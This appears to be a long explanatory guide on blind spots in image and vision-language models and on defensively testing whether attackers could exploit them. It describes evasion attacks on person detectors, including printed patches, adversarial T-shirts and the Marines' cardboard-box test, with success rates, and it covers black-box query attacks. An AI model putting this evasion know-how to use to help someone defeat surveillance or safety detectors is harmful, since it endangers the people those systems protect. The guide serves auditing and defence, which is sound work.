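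In that test the new background pointed to a wrong answer, so the network might have detected the digit but given more weight to the texture. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second version in which they marked each training picture with a single pixel whose position indicated the digit, then removed the pixel for the test. Nothing in the test pictures contradicted the digit, but the network still misclassified 74% of them. A test set made in the same way as the training set would not have revealed either failure.

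### The search, step by step

A warehouse camera might check whether boxes marked "this way up" are upright. If its supplier built the software on a general-purpose image network, a reviewer would want to know what that network ignores.

1. Fix an input. The reviewer takes a picture of an upright box and records its embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents it, and the system's answer.
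2. Search for a partner that a person would label differently but that has nearly the same embedding or output. The reviewer can look through a large collection of pictures, or have software alter a picture until the embeddings match. To decide what counts as "nearly the same", the reviewer measures how similar the embeddings of randomly chosen pictures are.
3. Have people confirm the difference. Several people label both pictures without knowing what the reviewer expects, and the pair counts only if most of them agree that the right answers differ.
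4. Group the pairs by what differs. One pair might be an accident, but if 30 pairs differ mainly in which way up the box is, the reviewer has found a blind spot.

The reviewer picked the pairs for being difficult, so they do not show how often the system fails in daily use. To measure that rate, the reviewer has to plant upside-down boxes and count the misses.

### Running a network backwards

Ordinary networks discard information at many steps, so nobody can reconstruct the picture from the output. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network in which every step can be undone. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 1,000 of those numbers are the class scores, and only these determine the label.

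This allowed them to construct matching inputs directly:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its class scores, z_s.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its remaining numbers, z_n.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get a new picture, x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new picture looks like B to a person, but it has exactly the same class scores as A, so the network gives both pictures the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The researchers could combine almost any visible content with almost any set of class scores.

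The network's accuracy was between that of two common designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It got 29.5% of the ImageNet validation pictures wrong, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The researchers found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, by adjusting pictures little by little until the scores approximately matched.

More training data would not necessarily have helped. In an artificial task, the network had to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, with radii 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

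### The usual loss and a proposed replacement

Jacobsen and colleagues explained the failure with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let y be the correct label and I(y; x) the information that the picture x gives about it. A network that can run backwards loses nothing, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the class that the unused numbers add to the class scores. Cross-entropy training increases I(y; z_s), the information about the class in the scores themselves. If one clue is enough to determine every label in the training data, the last term is zero and training cannot increase I(y; z_s) any further. The unused numbers may still contain a lot of information about the class, but it duplicates information in the scores. If the clue later disappears, the network does not use that information, because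 it never learned to. On MNIST, a second classifier trained on the unused numbers alone did better than the network's own class scores.

Their proposed loss uses such a second classifier during training:

loss = −ln p(correct label from z_s) + ln q(correct label from z_n)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and q is the probability the second classifier assigns to it. The second classifier learns to increase q, while the network learns to increase p and reduce q. The network can do both only by moving everything that reveals the class out of the unused numbers and into the scores. The researchers also added a term to keep training stable.

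After this training, swapping the unused numbers between two digits changed only the handwriting style. The new loss also reduced errors in the tests with misleading clues.

| Errors in the test | Ordinary network, usual loss | Reversible network, usual loss | Reversible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway pixel removed | 74% | 57% | 35% |
| Textures paired at random | 88% | 74% | 60% |

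Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to almost 38 and around 28 percentage points, but these compare the new method with an ordinary network. When the same reversible network is trained with and without the new loss, the improvements are about 22 and 14 points. Even with the new loss, the error rate was 60% when the backgrounds were misleading. All these results are for small pictures of digits.

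### When robustness training goes too far

Networks can also be too sensitive, so an attacker can often change a network's answer with an alteration that a person would not notice. A common defence is to train the network to keep its answer under every change smaller than a chosen size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this defence can make a network ignore changes that alter the input's meaning.

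In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. If a designer requires the network to ignore any change of up to 25 pixels, it has to classify both pictures as a 3. With a limit of 10 pixels, the network can recognise the 5, but a harmless change of 30 pixels may still cause it to misclassify a picture. No limit prevents both errors, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed.

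Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that would solve the problem is as hard as the original task. Such a measure would always place pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings, so software could use it to label any new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

To test this on MNIST, they wrote a program that took a digit, found the most similar training picture of a different digit, and copied enough of the difference to change what people saw. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

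Some alterations typically changed about 25 pixels. Others could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the networks agreed with people about pictures whose label had changed.

| Kind of alteration | Ordinary network | Five networks trained or designed to resist small changes |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 27% to 58% |
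| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

Each of the five protected networks did worse than the ordinary one on every kind of alteration. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε, and the networks' labels matched people's less often as ε increased.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that it would give the test set's label for at least 87% of the digits, even if someone changed every pixel by up to 0.4. The proof was correct, but it assumed that such changes never alter the right answer. The network agreed with people on 63% of 100 automatically altered digits and only 12% of 50 digits altered by hand. People gave different labels from the originals to 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so the network did about as well as one that never changed its answer.

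Ordinary accuracy tests do not expose this, because the digits in MNIST are centred, upright and tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after large changes in brightness. A network can therefore rely on that number and do well on both the usual test and the robustness test, although the number has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

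Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. For photographs, they offer an argument and examples. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph as much, measured over all pixels, as random noise that a person would hardly see. A reviewer who receives a robustness certificate should therefore look at pictures altered up to the certified limit and check that they still show the same thing.

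### Noise that a network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same internal activity in a network as a particular photograph or sound. They did not try to change the meaning. They call the result a model metamer, after the colour-science term for physically different lights that look the same to people.

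Researchers could match the network's activity for two inputs at any stage. If two inputs match closely at one stage, they also match at all later stages, so comparing stages shows where the network starts to discard information that people need for recognition. An input counted as a metamer of the original only if the two produced far more similar activity than random pairs of inputs did and the network gave both the same label.

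People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. All ten standard image networks showed this pattern, as did two speech networks, for which people picked the spoken word from a list of 793.

The networks' reliance on texture does not explain the result. Training on pictures with altered textures makes networks depend more on shape, but the metamers of two networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise. Metamers of networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise.

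Training networks to resist small malicious changes made their metamers easier to recognise. This need not contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues made limited changes to real digits and looked at the final answer, while Feather and colleagues placed no limit on the changes and matched the activity inside the network. A network can ignore fewer strange patterns overall and still ignore limited changes to a real picture that it should notice. Among 25 networks trained to resist malicious changes, the link between robustness and recognisable metamers was weak and not statistically significant.

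Metamers show that a network discards something important and roughly where this happens, but a warehouse manager could not use them to predict which boxes the system will misjudge. A security camera is unlikely ever to record one of these noise patterns, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern that could be used to group them.

### Pictures that CLIP places close together

Pairs of ordinary photographs are easier to interpret. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of different photographs that CLIP treats as the same. CLIP is a widely used image encoder, a network that turns a picture into an embedding. It learned by matching pictures with their captions. A caption might mention a dog on a lawn but not which way the dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder keep that detail.

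To find pictures that look different to a person, the researchers used a second encoder, DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without text. They measured the similarity of embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. From two large image collections, they selected pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. The method cannot find differences that neither encoder captures.

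The researchers wrote simple questions about the differences within each pair, such as whether a dog was facing left or right. The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. They gave it to vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model that uses the encoder's output to answer questions. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing would score 25%.

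People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their errors were spread at random. In late 2023, only two of the tested models, GPT-4V and Gemini, scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. LLaVA, an open model that uses CLIP, got 5.5% of pairs right. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model often gave the same answer for both pictures, since it would then be right about one of them but get no point for the pair.

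The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, position, text and viewpoint. They then tested ten versions of CLIP and related encoders on pairs of pictures and captions for each pattern. Average scores ranged from 19% to 39%, and the largest encoder, with about 5 billion parameters, scored 33%. Only "colour and appearance" and "an object's state" improved clearly with larger encoders and more data. Each pattern had just 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost 7 points.

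### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The MMVP scores from 2023 are weak evidence about current models. Encoders have changed too. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a way to retrain CLIP to capture more visual detail, and reports significantly better results than the original CLIP on the same nine patterns.

The scores in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a newer and broader test, suggest rapid progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on three groups of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 66%, 82% and 84%. Qwen3.5-397B, an open vision-language model, scored 53%, 67% and 70%. One of the groups covers language and knowledge, so not all of this progress is in vision, and we can't infer from the scores how the models would do on CLIP-blind pairs.

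A model can also score well without responding to what the picture shows. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on classic visual illusions, such as two equal lines that look different in length, and on versions altered so that the correct answer changes. Many models kept their old answer, which suggests that they recognised a famous illusion and repeated what is usually said about it. A reviewer can run the same test without access to a model's internals, by checking that the model's answer changes when an edit changes the correct answer and stays the same otherwise.

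### Is the image encoder at fault, or the language model?

When a vision-language model gives the same answer for two different pictures, the encoder may have lost the difference, or the language model may have failed to use it. The answer looks the same either way, but the developer needs a better encoder if the encoder lost the difference. If the encoder kept it, a better encoder may not help, and the developer has to improve how the language model uses it.

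Tong and colleagues blamed the encoder, at least in part. Models that used CLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP itself, with a correlation above 0.7, but with only nine patterns, a correlation of that size is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. Changing the encoder is a more direct test. When they gave LLaVA a mixture of three quarters DINOv2 and one quarter CLIP features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but it became worse at following instructions. Alternating features from the two encoders avoided most of that decline, but raised the score of the newer LLaVA-1.5 only from 24.7% to 28.0%.

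Two images can have very similar CLIP embeddings that still preserve the difference between them. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, and a later stage could learn to use that gap. LLaVA also receives at least 256 vectors from the encoder for each image, which can hold details that a single summary embedding leaves out.

Researchers can look for the missing detail with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal numbers. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to the encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model's output, then compared the probes' results with the model's answers. If a probe can read which way a dog is facing from the encoder but the model answers wrongly, the loss probably happens after the encoder.

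Several recent probe studies point to the language model:

- *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could read the positions of data points in charts from the encoder, but that the language model often struggled to use them.
- *Sophon* (2026) reports that probes identified directions with 83% to 85% accuracy in every encoder tested, including CLIP. Open models of about 7 billion parameters lost this information on the way to the answer. In about 25% to 30% of cases, a model described the picture correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its description.
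- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) covers 83 cases in which altering the picture barely affected one model's answer. Probes on the encoders of six models could tell altered pictures from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, although the models' answers changed at most about 13% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a coin toss would also tell altered from original half of the time. Noticing that a picture has changed is also easier than knowing the right answer.

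In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each explanation applies. They asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, then used probes to check whether the model's internal numbers contained the evidence for the correct answer. The evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

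Since probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a cautious lower limit. They added noise to the object in each picture and checked how often the probe then reported that the evidence was missing. If m is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and n is the share after adding noise, then

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m/n

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%, and the published limit implies that n is about 69%. If we cautiously assume that the probe detects missing evidence only 69% of the time, evidence could be missing in up to 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of the errors. In at least 77.5% of the errors, then, the model would have failed to use evidence that was there. The equivalent minimum for Qwen is 61.0%.

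As a further check, the researchers increased the models' attention to the part of the picture that contained the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though they had supplied the object's location.

Other studies suggest that encoders still lose some detail. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examined LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers further trained an existing encoder, SigLIP, together with the language model. This left less visual information in the encoder's output than before. The language model improved on that output, but still did worse than the original SigLIP on three of six tasks, all of which involved marking out objects in a picture. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal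 LLMs* (2025) describes a model that takes features from three depths of CLIP, because the late layer that models usually use mostly captures a picture's overall meaning and often misses fine detail.

For colours, directions and points on a chart, recent evidence mostly suggests that the failure occurs in the language model, while the exact outlines of objects can get lost in the encoder. Colour was one of the two patterns that improved in larger encoders, so the high figures from Veikherman and colleagues may not hold for harder patterns such as counting or viewpoint. Probes need access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the probe studies used small open models. Large commercial models may behave differently.

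Probes can also mislead. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work, that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, such as learning meaningless labels. A probe that can learn such labels may be memorising examples instead of detecting information in the network. Researchers should also repeat the test without the picture, because a model may have learned that bananas are usually yellow without having seen one.

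### What access each test requires

| Test | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Swapping the unused numbers between pictures | A network built to run backwards, and all its parameters |
| Making metamers | The network's parameters and internal activity, and people to label the results |
| Finding pairs such as the CLIP-blind ones | Embeddings of many pictures from the tested encoder and from a second one |
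| Probing the encoder and the language model | Internal activity at several stages, and labelled pictures |
| Altering a picture until people change their label | Only the system's answers, and people to label the results |
| Editing a picture so that the correct answer reverses | Only the system's answers |

A reviewer may see only the warehouse system's answers, because the supplier keeps the network secret. The reviewer can still find pairs with an open encoder and test the closed system on them. Tong and colleagues did this when they tested GPT-4V and Gemini on pairs found with CLIP.

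A good result on borrowed pairs is weaker evidence than a bad one. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. A system that passes a test built from CLIP's blind spots may therefore have other blind spots that only a search of its own embeddings would find. The supplier can run that search without revealing the network, and the reviewer can ask to see the resulting pairs.

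## Testing whether someone could exploit a gap

When two different photographs have nearly the same embedding, the network is ignoring some difference between them. This blind spot is a security weakness only if someone can learn of it, produce an input that falls in it, and gain by doing so.

The reflective strips that defeated two cars' automatic braking in the IIHS trial meet the first two conditions, since IIHS published the result and anyone can buy such strips. But a pedestrian gains nothing when a car fails to brake, so this is mainly a safety problem. With the intrusion detector stide, the second condition is hard to meet. An attacker may know the window length and have plenty to gain, but still has to find system calls that look normal and do the damage.

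These answers can change even if the system stays the same. A former employee may reveal a setting, or a warehouse may start to store something worth stealing. A reviewer should date the assessment and repeat it when circumstances change.

### Three routes past a recognition system

Someone who wants to avoid triggering a report can keep the feature that the system looks for too weak to reach the threshold. The operator can counter this by lowering the threshold or adding up weak evidence over a longer time.

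Someone could also exploit a gap by resembling something that the system filters out on purpose. Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors work this way, and the gyrocopter that landed at the Capitol did it by accident. The operator then usually needs another feature or sensor.

Someone can also change the feature itself, so that a person still sees the same object but the property the software uses to decide is different. Printed patterns that hide people from detection software work this way, as do pictures that exploit image scaling. How well a system works under such changes depends on whether it has other evidence to use.

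### The vocabulary of NIST and MITRE

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for attacks and sorts them by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training and can create a new blind spot. The tests described here deal with evasion.

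The taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's design but not its parameters.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public list of software and hardware weaknesses called CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration). Entry CWE-1039 describes products that recognise complex inputs, such as images or sound, but do not properly handle inputs modified to make them detect the wrong thing. This wording fits misidentifying an object, such as reading a stop sign as a yield sign, better than failing to report a person at all. The entry also does not separate feature-level from threshold-level blind spots, so a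 reviewer who cites it still has to say where the system lost the evidence.

### Planning a defensive test

Suppose a museum's security staff want to know whether a thief could cross the yard at night without setting off an alarm. Cameras cover the yard, and software scans the video for people.

The museum first writes down what it assumes about who the thief is and what they know. A stranger who has seen the cameras from the street is a black-box attacker. Someone who used to work for the installer may know the software but not the current threshold. Both can choose what to wear and how to move but can't change the program.

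The next decision is the budget: how much time, money and how many attempts the thief has. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a website that answers anyone, and an impossible one for a yard with a guard. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

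1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So the same 5% may be tolerable in the yard, where the first failure can end in an arrest, but far too high for a login page.

The museum then has to define success for the whole system. Suppose that a printed shirt hides its wearer in 57% of video frames, that frames are independent, and that the thief is in view for ten of them. If one detection triggers the alarm, the thief's chance of getting across without setting it off is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If the alarm requires three detections in a row, a rule that many designers would add to reduce false alarms, that chance rises to 63% with the same shirt and detector.

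Frames are not independent, because a person looks much the same from one to the next. In the extreme case, the detector sees the thief either in all ten frames or in none, and the thief succeeds 57% of the time under both rules. The museum cannot tell from single-frame figures which case it is in. Testers have to cross the yard and count the alarms, and how many come early enough for a guard to respond.

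Testers should know how the defences work, because many defences have looked strong until someone who understood them tried to break them. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that defeated 13 proposed defences. CWE-1039 still suggests defensive distillation as a mitigation, although Vassilev and colleagues report that a well-known attack works against it.

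A real thief would probably know less than such a tester, so the result may be too pessimistic. The museum can repeat the test with people who have been told nothing. The difference between the two results shows how much of the museum's protection depends on secrecy.

The testers record every attempt and its conditions, including attempts that set off an alarm, because a method that succeeds three times in three attempts is probably more reliable than one that succeeds three times in 300. They also need a control, such as the same person crossing in ordinary clothes, to check whether the disguise or poor light explains a success. If informed testers fail 60 times in a row, their success rate under those conditions is probably below 5%, but a more skilled attacker might do better.

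### Printed patterns in 2019 and 2020

The best-studied way of changing a feature is a printed pattern that a person holds or wears. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) tested such a pattern on YOLOv2, an object detector published in 2017. With the pattern pasted into photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87%, so covering part of a person explains some, but not most, of the effect. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed version and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no count.

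In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed people walking in a printed T-shirt next to others in ordinary clothes, and measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues photographed posters and shirts at many locations. They separately recorded partial successes, in which the detector drew a box around less than half of the person. A third group tested printed clothes in *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020).

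| Study | Detector | Success in digital pictures | Success in front of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | Not counted |
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Measured differently | About 50% with the best shirts |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | 87% | Up to 100% static, 77% moving |

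The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different scenes and counted success differently. The figures for Xu and colleagues come from the July 2020 version of their paper. Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems’ blind spots* gave higher figures, 63% and 52%.

Wu and colleagues explain that a detector is harder to fool than a program that only labels pictures because it considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes around each person. If the pattern defeats one box, the detector can still find the person in another. To test whether any busy pattern would work, they held their best pattern upside down. It performed poorly, so the pattern exploited something specific the detector had learned.

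To find out why patterns lose strength outside the computer, they also dressed small paper printouts of people in paper patterns and photographed them. The patterns worked only slightly better on these flat dolls than on large posters, although the paper was a faithful copy. The researchers concluded that the camera probably causes most of the loss when it processes and compresses the picture.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

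Newer patterns work better on moving people. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests several worn patterns against detectors for cameras mounted on roadside and other infrastructure. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these patterns, AdvTexture, which was designed to work from several directions. The table shows how often the software still detected the wearer.

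| Pattern | Standing | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch | 75% | 85% | 83% | 73% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

The detector rarely detected a standing person wearing either of the last two patterns, but it detected them considerably more often when they walked. If these percentages are shares of frames, a system that raises an alarm after one detection would still catch nearly everyone who walked past, unless the missed frames came in long runs.

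*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a person was filmed from a car approaching from 20 metres away. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the person reliably when they held blank paper. When they held a printed attack pattern instead, it missed them for more than two consecutive seconds after the car came within 4 metres.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a car that takes over two seconds to cover 4 metres is travelling at less than about 7 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would cover that distance in under 0.4 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 9 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the person well before the last 4 metres. The researchers call the test simple and say they could not strictly control the conditions.

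### Do the results carry over to real sites?

Attacks that use printed patterns become less effective with distance. The T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres from the camera, but beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a similar trend in 540 frames of a printed pattern. The detector's average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Two defences effectively removed the pattern, but a third, which had done well on digital pictures, often mistook people for patterns.

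Xu and colleagues also found that the success rate dropped sharply when the wearer turned 30 degrees from the camera, and that it fell from 64% indoors to 47% outdoors. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) mapped the effect of viewpoint more systematically. They built three-dimensional computer models of real scenes, put a fixed pattern in each, and viewed it from many positions. Patterns that worked from one view often failed outside a narrow range around it.

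The method's success rates agreed to 99.3% with those from photographs of real patterns in seven scenes. The usual method, which stretches a flat pattern and pastes it into a picture, reached 93.5%. The usual method's worst errors came in close views from the side, where it could predict high success although the real pattern almost never worked. Some published success rates from digital tests may therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to the camera.

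Researchers have repeatedly widened the range of angles from which a pattern can hide a person from a detector. Hu and colleagues made clothing that works from more than one angle because earlier patterns failed when the wearer turned. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports some effect even at extreme angles, although results were erratic and weakened with distance. At longer distances, the detector also found fewer people who had no pattern or a random one, so testers without a control can mistake an ordinary miss for a successful attack.

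An attacker often does not know which detector a site uses. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, patterns made for one detector succeeded against another only 10% to 13% of the time. Wu and colleagues found much better transfer in digital pictures, but their shirts transferred poorly. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report a pattern that works better than earlier ones against several detectors. They also say that earlier patterns of this kind were often unstable when physical conditions changed.

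There is less evidence on tracking. Most of these studies count frames or photographs, and Yuan and Zhang limit their method to mostly static scenes. The car test is more relevant because it measures how long the person stays undetected, but it does not show what a complete braking system would have done.

A second sensor does not necessarily close the gap. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model which combines several kinds of data can still fail when an attacker manipulates only one of them, and that researchers have also attacked several at once. A separate radar with its own alarm is a stronger safeguard against a printed pattern than a combined model, because radar does not measure colour. But if the site raises an alarm only when the camera and the radar agree, an attacker can prevent the alarm by fooling only the camera.

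The tests show that a person at close range can hide from a known detector in many frames. They do not show that someone could reliably cross a site guarded by tracking and a second sensor.

Attackers may not need printed patterns. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), in which real attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found that people had tried to fool its face checks more than 80,000 times in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of someone else. They were seeking a false match rather than a miss, and the figure does not measure how many succeeded. Even so, a sensible test starts with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image.

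### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which Marines used simple tricks to evade a detection system. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of the sensor for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

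All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. According to Scharre, the software had learned what walking people look like, and these movements and shapes were absent from its training.

The story is weakly sourced. Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, told it to Scharre. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) is not independent confirmation, because it repeats the story from Scharre's book, with yards instead of metres. Neither retelling gives the detector's scores or cites a DARPA report. They also don't mention a control, so we don't know whether the software would have detected someone who walked up to it normally that day. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.

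The test did have a clear measure of success for the whole system, which many of the printed-pattern studies lack. The Marines also had a good idea of what the software had been trained on and could choose their own methods. A museum could run a similar test with a few volunteers, a blanket and a box.

### What operators can watch for

A successful evasion raises no alarm, but the attempts before it may leave traces. Operators can look for the following signs, most of which come from CWE-1039:

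- repeated scores just below the threshold, from the same account or at the same place
- scores that are unusually high or low compared with normal operation
- inputs unlike those in the training and test data
- disagreement between two models, or between a camera and a motion sensor
- a sudden drop in accuracy on cases with known answers

To notice repeated near-threshold scores, the operator has to store scores that did not lead to a report. The operator also has to know how many near-threshold scores are normal, because a night cleaner who bends over a trolley could produce a series of them.

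The phishing study suggests that such a review can find attacks. The detector sent cases it could not classify with confidence to human analysts, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of them, or about 2%. But the review would have missed any attack that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. An attacker can also practise on a similar model elsewhere and develop a method that works on the first attempt against the real system.

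Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so software that flags manipulated inputs is not an easy solution. Training a model on such examples makes it more resistant, but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. It can also make the model ignore changes that matter, as the experiments with altered digits showed.

### Whether to publish a known gap

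Publication can help an attacker meet the first condition for exploiting a blind spot. When Southwest Research Institute, a US engineering organisation, announced patterns that hid objects from detection software, security officials saw a serious risk. In Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can ‘trick’ object detection systems sounds familiar alarm*, one said that someone was very likely to use such a technique in an attack. This concern is strongest when a fix takes years, for example because every site needs a new sensor.

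Abe Garza, one of the institute's engineers, argued that the first step towards fixing such weaknesses is to test the algorithms. Publishing a weakness lets other people test for it, lets buyers avoid the product or add a guard, and puts pressure on a supplier who would rather do nothing. Secrecy protects little if the gap is easy to find, and people can think of trying a mask or a cardboard box without reading a research paper.

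A tester who finds a gap can tell the supplier and the affected operators first, agree on a publication date, and later publish the kind of failure and the conditions under which it occurs, without instructions for exploiting it. NORAD's commander did something similar in 2023, when he described the radar filters to reporters only after the command had adjusted them.

If no fix is available, whether to publish the gap depends on who needs the warning and who could misuse it. Road workers need to know that reflective strips may hide them from some cars, and few people could misuse that knowledge. The museum can phone the few people who need to know about a gap in its yard, while a public report would mostly help thieves.

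## Finding groups of failures in labelled data

Testers posing as thieves find only the gaps they think to look for. If a reviewer has thousands of examples with known answers, software can also search a model's mistakes for groups that nobody thought to test. This is called slice discovery. A slice is a subset of the data defined by a describable property, such as pedestrians at night, and the software looks for slices on which the model does much worse than on the rest.

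The audit of the UK police face search could compare error rates by gender, ethnicity and age because those properties were recorded. Slice discovery is meant for properties that nobody has recorded.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model labels 10,000 test images with 95% accuracy overall, but with only 60% accuracy on the 200 that show pedestrians at night.

| | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
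|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 420 | 95.7% |
| All images | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The slice contains 2% of the images and 16% of the errors. If the model did as well at night as on everything else, its overall accuracy would rise only from 95% to 95.7%, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between versions. Reading through the errors does not make the slice obvious either, because only about one in six comes from it.

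### The usual algorithm

Most methods follow roughly the same steps.

1. Run the model on labelled examples that it did not see in training. Networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so there are few errors there to search.
2. Compute an embedding of each example, either from the model itself or from a separate network such as CLIP.
3. Combine the embedding with the model's errors, loss or confidence, so that examples end up close together if they look alike and the model handles them equally badly.
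4. Cluster the examples, which means dividing them into groups of near neighbours.
5. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them.
6. Describe what the members of each high-ranking cluster have in common. A person can do this, or a language model can draft the description.
7. Collect fresh examples that fit the description and measure the error rate again.

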